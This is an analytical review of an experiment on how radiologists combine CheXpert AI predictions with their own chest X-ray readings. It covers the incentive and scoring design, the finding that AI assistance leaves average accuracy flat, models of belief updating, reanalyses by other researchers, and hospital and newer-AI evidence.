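Paying readers directly according to their error could lead those who dislike risk to misreport their beliefs, and the random draw avoids this. Suppose Dr. Brandt were paid $120 × (1 − squared error). An honest report of 30% would earn her $109.20 if the finding is absent and $61.20 if it is present, or $94.80 on average. A report of 50% would earn her $90 either way. If she dislikes risk, she might prefer the certain $90 and report a probability she doesn't believe. With the random draw, she gets either $120 or nothing, so she does best by maximizing her chance of winning, however she feels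 about risk.

The actual bonus differed from this example. Most readers would have won with a uniform draw between 0 and 1, so the researchers must have made low numbers more likely in order to get 30% winners in the pilot. With that change, the proof for a single finding no longer holds exactly, but luck largely averages out over 60 or more cases, so reducing the expected error remains close to the best strategy. Averaging also means one careless answer hardly affects the chance of winning.

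A more serious problem is that the instructions given to readers described a different rule from the one in the manuscript. The instructions promised the gift card for answers close to the average response of an independent group of radiologists, whereas the manuscript describes scoring against the standard's 0 or 1. If Dr. Brandt is sure that the experts' average is 30%, she should report 30% according to the instructions. But under the manuscript's rule she would score best by reporting 0%, because an average of 30% makes the finding count as absent.

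The instructions also told the radiologists that reporting their best estimate gave them the highest chance of winning, and said the exact rule was available on request. (The main text of the manuscript instead mentions a link to a full mathematical description.) Not showing the formula by default was probably sensible. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation* tested the same scoring rule with a probability that participants knew, and found that clear information on the incentives led to error rates above 40%.

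The bonus made little difference to accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues compared readers with and without it in all four information conditions and found no joint effect on the deviation from the diagnostic standard (p = 0.95). With the X-ray only, the estimated effect was practically zero, with a standard error of 0.011, so an improvement of more than about 0.02, a tenth of the average deviation, is unlikely. They detected no joint effect on active time either (p = 0.37).

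Readers with the bonus responded more to the AI, but the difference may well be chance. Without the clinical history, AI assistance moved them 0.054 closer to its predictions, compared with 0.033 for readers without the bonus. The difference of 0.021 (standard error 0.008) would be significant on its own, but the joint test of all the bonus effects on this outcome is not (p = 0.17). The test suggests that paying for accuracy would not have changed the main results much, although a possible $120 is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient.

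### The deviation from the diagnostic standard

The main measure of accuracy is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the diagnostic standard. If a radiologist reports 30%, the deviation is 0.7 when the finding is present and 0.3 when it is absent. This measure is easy to understand, but unlike the squared error used for the bonus, it does not always reward radiologists for reporting their true beliefs.

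A simple example, which is not from Agarwal and colleagues, shows the problem. Suppose that 30% of cases like the one in front of Dr. Brandt have the finding. She first reports 10%, then sees the AI's prediction and correctly moves to 30%:

| | Report of 10% | Report of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected absolute deviation** | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
| **Expected squared error** | 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |

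Her belief has improved, so the squared error falls, but the absolute deviation rises. In general, if the true chance is q and she reports r, the expected absolute deviation is q + r(1 − 2q). When q is below one half, this is smallest at r = 0, so a reader who reports zero does better on this measure, on average, than one who reports the true chance.

Because disease is uncommon in the sample, someone who set both top-level findings to 0% for every patient would have an average deviation of 0.147, compared with 0.22 for the actual readers. The readers do better than this person on squared error, but only about as well as someone who answered 14.7% every time. The published mean and standard deviation of the deviation imply a mean squared error of about 0.13. One reason for the large errors is that the readers' probabilities averaged 23%, which was too high by the diagnostic standard. The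 readers were much better at ranking patients, which AUROC measures.

The flaw could affect one of the main findings, that AI assistance makes radiologists less accurate when the AI's prediction is uncertain. If the AI predicts 40%, a radiologist may raise a low probability estimate, and the absolute deviation could then increase even if the new estimate is better.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that wrong decisions, meaning follow-up decisions that do not match the standard, became more common when the AI was uncertain. This measure helps, but it has a similar weakness because it counts a false alarm and a miss equally. Suppose the true chance is 40% and Dr. Brandt considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm. If the AI leads her to raise her probability from 10% to 40%, she switches to following up, and her chance of a wrong decision rises from 40% to 60%. Yet the expected harm,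 counting a false alarm as 1, falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The readers' decisions fit this pattern. They recommended follow-up in 31% of judgments and matched the standard in 73.2%, which implies that about four in five wrong decisions were false alarms.

To test whether absolute deviation simply penalizes good use of uncertain predictions, the researchers used it to score a simulated ideal reader, who combines the AI's prediction correctly with the radiologist's own information. They built this reader by training a statistical model to predict the diagnostic standard from the AI's predictions and the probabilities each radiologist had reported without AI. If the measure did penalize good use of uncertain predictions, the ideal reader should also have done worse with AI. Instead, its deviation fell across the whole range of AI predictions, including the middle range where the actual readers' deviation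 rose.

Some of the ideal reader's advantage may come from correcting radiologists' habit of reporting probabilities that are too high, rather than from the AI. Its model can make this correction because it learned from the diagnostic standard how often findings are present. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues separately recalibrated the reported probabilities to match how often findings were present under the standard. AI assistance still increased the deviation when its predictions were uncertain, so inflated probabilities are less likely to explain the result.

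## What each design found and how far the findings carry

AI assistance changed what readers reported but did not make them more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effects below for the two top-level findings. They pooled all three designs for every estimate except active time, which excludes design 3. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Outcome | Average with X-ray only | Effect of AI | Effect of history | Interaction |
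|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the AI's prediction** | 0.212 | −0.040 (0.003) | −0.001 (0.002) | 0.002 (0.003) |
| **Deviation from the diagnostic standard** | 0.226 | 0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) | 0.001 (0.005) |
| **Active time in seconds** | 154.3 | 5.9 (2.3) | 8.1 (2.5) | −1.2 (3.5) |

AI assistance closed about a fifth of the gap between readers' reports and the AI's predictions, but given the standard error, it is unlikely to have raised average accuracy by more than about 0.005, or 2%. The clinical history reduced the deviation by 4%. The interaction between AI assistance and the history is close to zero, so the experiment found no sign that the history helped readers judge when to overrule the AI.

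The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than 78% of readers. A statistical combination of its predictions with the readers' own reports reached 0.88, so the reports contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. The AI's rank varied with the group of readers, from the 67th percentile in design 2 to the 82nd in design 1. It varied even more with the radiological finding. The AI beat 89% of readers on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 43% on pneumothorax, air around the lung that makes it collapse.

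The three designs produced similar estimates of the effect of AI assistance. Assistance moved reports toward the prediction by 0.040 in design 1, by 0.030 to 0.039 in the four sessions of design 2, and by 0.046 in design 3. Chance can easily explain these differences (p = 0.61). The estimated effects on the deviation from the standard all lie between −0.002 and 0.009. The similarity across designs is reassuring because memory and a second look, the main worries in designs 2 and 3, cannot affect design 1.

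### Why the average is flat

The flat average combines gains and losses. Assistance brought readers closer to the diagnostic standard when the AI gave a probability below 20%, but took them further from it when the prediction was in the middle of the scale.

Designs 2 and 3 allow a more detailed analysis because they pair each radiologist's readings of a case with and without AI. For each unaided reading, the researchers estimated how much the AI prediction should change the radiologist's assessment, given what she had already reported. They compared this with how much her assessment would change if she treated the prediction as independent of her own reading.

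| Where treating the AI as independent would lead | Share of assessments | Observed effect of AI on deviation | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right direction, not too far** | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.024 |
| **Right direction, too far** | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.017 |
| **Wrong direction** | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.009 |

The last column adds up to 0.002, almost the same as the pooled estimate. A quarter of the assessments improved a lot, and the rest got slightly worse.

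These group effects probably overstate the AI's influence, because the researchers sorted assessments partly by the unaided report and then used the same report as the baseline. Suppose Dr. Brandt carelessly reports 60% for a healthy patient, and the AI gives a low probability. The case is likely to fall into the first group, and she would probably report a lower probability on another reading even without AI.

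Yu and colleagues show how misleading this reversion to the mean can be in these data. When they measured readers' unaided error and gain from AI on the same cases, weaker readers seemed to gain much more, but the association was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. The same problem affects the experiment's result that AI harms readers who are confident that a finding is absent. It does not affect the breakdown by the AI's prediction, because that prediction does not depend on the reader's performance.

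### How readers revised their reports

To describe the revisions, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation based on work by the economist David Grether. It uses log-odds, which turn a probability p into log[p / (1 − p)]. On this scale 50% becomes zero, lower probabilities are negative, and independent pieces of evidence can simply be added:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

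In the best-fitting version of the model, the evidence from the AI is the log-odds of the finding given the AI's prediction, minus the log-odds among all patients. A radiologist who took both this evidence and their own view at face value would give each a weight of 1. For the top-level findings, the researchers estimated a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 on the radiologist's own view (d). They use the term "automation neglect" for giving the AI less weight than one's own view.

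Suppose 15% of all patients have airspace opacity, the AI's prediction implies a 40% chance for this patient, and Dr. Brandt reports 20% without AI. Her own log-odds are −1.386. The evidence from the AI is −0.405 − (−1.735) = 1.33. With the estimated weights, her new log-odds are

0.26 × 1.33 + 0.88 × (−1.386) = −0.87

which corresponds to 29%. If both weights were 1, she would report 49%.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain why assistance makes some readings worse. If a reader weighs her own view correctly and the AI's evidence points in the right direction, even a small adjustment in that direction helps. The researchers therefore proposed a second error, signal dependence neglect, in which a reader treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading although both come from the same X-ray. Dr. Brandt may already have considered the shadow that influenced the AI's prediction.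 Suppose that only 15% of patients have the finding when a reader reports 20% and the AI implies 40%. Dr. Brandt should then have lowered her estimate from 20% to 15%, but she raised it to 29%.

The readers' average reports show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, readers raised their probabilities, whereas the estimated ideal reader would have lowered them. The researchers also compared three versions of the equation using a statistic that is higher when the fit is worse. It was 3.3 for the version with signal dependence neglect, and 32.2 and 29.3 for two versions in which readers allow for the overlap. In the group where treating the AI as independent moves readers in the wrong direction, AI increased the observed deviation by 0.042. The version with signal dependence neglect implies an increase of 0.023, whereas the version with automation neglect alone implies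 a decrease of 0.060.

The preferred version is less accurate about the size of the changes. It implies an improvement of only 0.018 in the group where readers improved by 0.095. Reversion to the mean would produce a gap like this.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers did not pre-register the estimation or the tests between versions. They also have to assume that a reader's reported probabilities capture everything relevant that she and the AI both saw in the image. If she noticed something but did not express it on the sliders, the estimate of how far she should move could be wrong.

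The evidence for automation neglect also depends on taking the reported probabilities literally. When the researchers used recalibrated unaided reports, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, each with a standard error of 0.02. The two weights are then nearly equal, which leaves little support for the claim that readers favor their own view over the AI's. The evidence for signal dependence neglect holds up better, because the version of the model that includes it still fits best.

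Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its advice), give a reason to doubt the equation itself. They asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI recommended an answer. Participants revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a confident belief. The equation implies small revisions in those cases, because even a large step in log-odds changes a probability near 0 or 1 very little. Two other rules predicted the participants' answers better. Under one, people keep their belief if it already fits the recommendation and otherwise move it part of the way to 50%.

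This result does not transfer directly to the radiologists, who were experts and saw probabilities instead of a bare recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a more flexible equation with squared terms, and the line between following up and not following up barely changed. Kovach and colleagues note that the preferred model outperformed 11 others in the 2023 version of the radiology study. But neither check included the rules that did better with the photographs, so the equation is best seen as a useful summary of the radiologists' behavior and may not describe how they think.

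Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. For airspace opacity, radiologists would read about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis were very costly, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This division depends on the errors described above. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI.

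### Results under other diagnostic standards

The AI's rank depends heavily on whose judgment counts as correct. The effects of AI assistance and clinical history also depend on this, but most remain small. The effects below have standard errors of 0.003 or 0.004.

| Diagnostic standard | Percentile of the AI among readers | Effect of AI on deviation | Effect of history on deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
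| **Five experts (main standard)** | 78 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| **Five experts, lower threshold** | 78 | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| **Five experts, clear cases only** | 61 | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| **Five experts, continuous** | Not reported | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| **Other readers, with history** | 43 | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| **Other readers, X-ray only** | 48 | +0.019 | +0.003 |

When the standards are built from other participants' readings, the AI does no better than a typical reader, and AI assistance makes readers slightly worse. Part of this harm arises because those readings were made without AI, so a reader who moves toward the AI will tend to move away from the standard, even if the AI is right. Similarly, the benefit of seeing the patient's clinical history disappears when the standard comes from people who saw only the X-ray.

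The same caution applies to the main standard, because the five experts also had the history. The estimated benefit also shrinks to 0.002 (standard error 0.003) when the researchers recalibrate the reported probabilities.

The continuous standard may be the fairest test of AI assistance because it does not penalize a well-founded report of 30%. By this standard, AI assistance helps slightly, reducing the deviation by about 3%. Agarwal and colleagues report that uncertain AI predictions still make readers perform worse under it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the pattern of gains and losses than for an average effect of exactly zero.

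Experts often disagree about such images. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) analyzes how five radiologists labeled 500 X-rays in CheXpert's test set. All five agreed that atelectasis was present in 32 and absent in 200. They disagreed about more than half of the images, so any rule for turning their opinions into a yes or no will settle many cases somewhat arbitrarily.

### Reanalyses of the readings

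Three other studies use the experiment's data to examine who benefits from AI and how it changes follow-up decisions. Yu and colleagues looked for characteristics that predict how much a reader gains from AI across 15 findings. None of the following did: years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools or unaided skill. The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more. Inaccurate predictions made readers worse on all findings combined and on half of the individual findings.

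Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed all 227 readers but scored their answers differently, counting one as correct if the reader's estimate and the experts' average were on the same side of 50%. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, or about one more correct answer in 200. This does not contradict the flat average, since Martin used 15 findings and ignored how confident readers were. Someone who always answered "absent" would have scored higher than the readers did with or without AI.

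Martin also found that readers gained more from AI if they were less accurate without it, or if their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. Among equally accurate readers, calibration that was one standard deviation better was associated with an additional gain of 0.49 percentage points. Like Yu and colleagues, he measured a reader's traits on different cases from the one used to measure the gain. But the association with calibration is not significant in design 1 or design 2 alone, or with another common measure of calibration.

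Martin's paper also explains why Yu and colleagues had only 140 readers. Yu and colleagues' code drops participants assigned to see AI predictions sequentially and keeps those who saw them at the same time as the case. The public dataset does not show which group each participant was in, so other researchers cannot easily check whether the timing mattered.

In *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Patel analyzed 40,285 follow-up decisions. Adding AI to the history raised the odds of recommending follow-up by 56% when the AI's confidence was at or above its median, and lowered them by 12% when it was below. The AI therefore affected what readers would do for a patient as well as the numbers they entered. These odds do not show whether the changes were right. AI assistance could also influence which findings crossed the 10% threshold for follow-up.

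### What happens in hospitals

A remote study of past cases cannot show how radiologists adapt to an AI they use every day. Readers in design 2 worked with CheXpert over a few months, but they did not see what later happened to the patients. In a hospital, radiologists can use follow-up scans and treatment to learn when to trust the AI.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists after an American hospital system introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 CT scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then stayed about the same. The time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis did not change, although each radiologist was reading almost twice as many of these scans per month.

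This suggests that a short experiment could miss a large change in how radiologists use AI. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or may just have started deferring to it. Their figures measure agreement with the AI, which is weak evidence of accuracy. The task was also different, since the AI gave a yes-or-no answer, marked the suspicious area and moved flagged scans to the front of the queue.

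Radiologists in the experiment also faced no legal liability. In practice, a radiologist who dismisses a warning and misses a disease may have to defend that decision, which could make radiologists reluctant to revise a probability downward. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their readers reported the higher of their own probability and the AI's. The readers did not do this, since they lowered their reported probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The test does not show how radiologists would respond if they could be sued.

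Legal responsibility also matters for the proposal to let the AI handle some cases alone. According to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, regulators and medical insurers have so far been reluctant to approve or pay for fully autonomous reading. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a version that Rajpurkar and others advocate, in which an AI clears normal images and passes abnormal ones to a radiologist. The article calls for pilot programs in real clinics to measure accuracy, efficiency and later outcomes.

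### Newer AI and written reports

CheXpert dates from 2019 and produces only a list of probabilities, while newer systems can draft the whole report. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues tested one of these newer systems on 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited the AI's draft and another wrote a report without it. A senior radiologist then reviewed both. The system can also use earlier X-rays and side views, which were not part of the CheXpert experiment.

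Junior radiologists with a draft took an average of 121 seconds per report, 18% less than the 148 seconds taken by those without one. Expert raters also scored their reports higher for quality, with an average of 4.36 compared with 4.12. In the CheXpert experiment, readers had to fill in the same form with or without AI, so a prediction gave them more to consider but no less work to do. The small increase in active time may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of an AI that does some of the writing.

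The evidence on accuracy is harder to compare. Bai and colleagues studied only junior radiologists, and different people wrote the reports with and without AI, so differences in skill could explain part of the gain. Their raters judged the quality of whole reports, whereas the CheXpert experiment scored probabilities for individual findings. A stronger AI would probably outperform more than 78% of the readers and give fewer uncertain predictions, the kind that did harm. But radiologists could still count the same evidence twice, because the AI's predictions would be based on the same X-ray.
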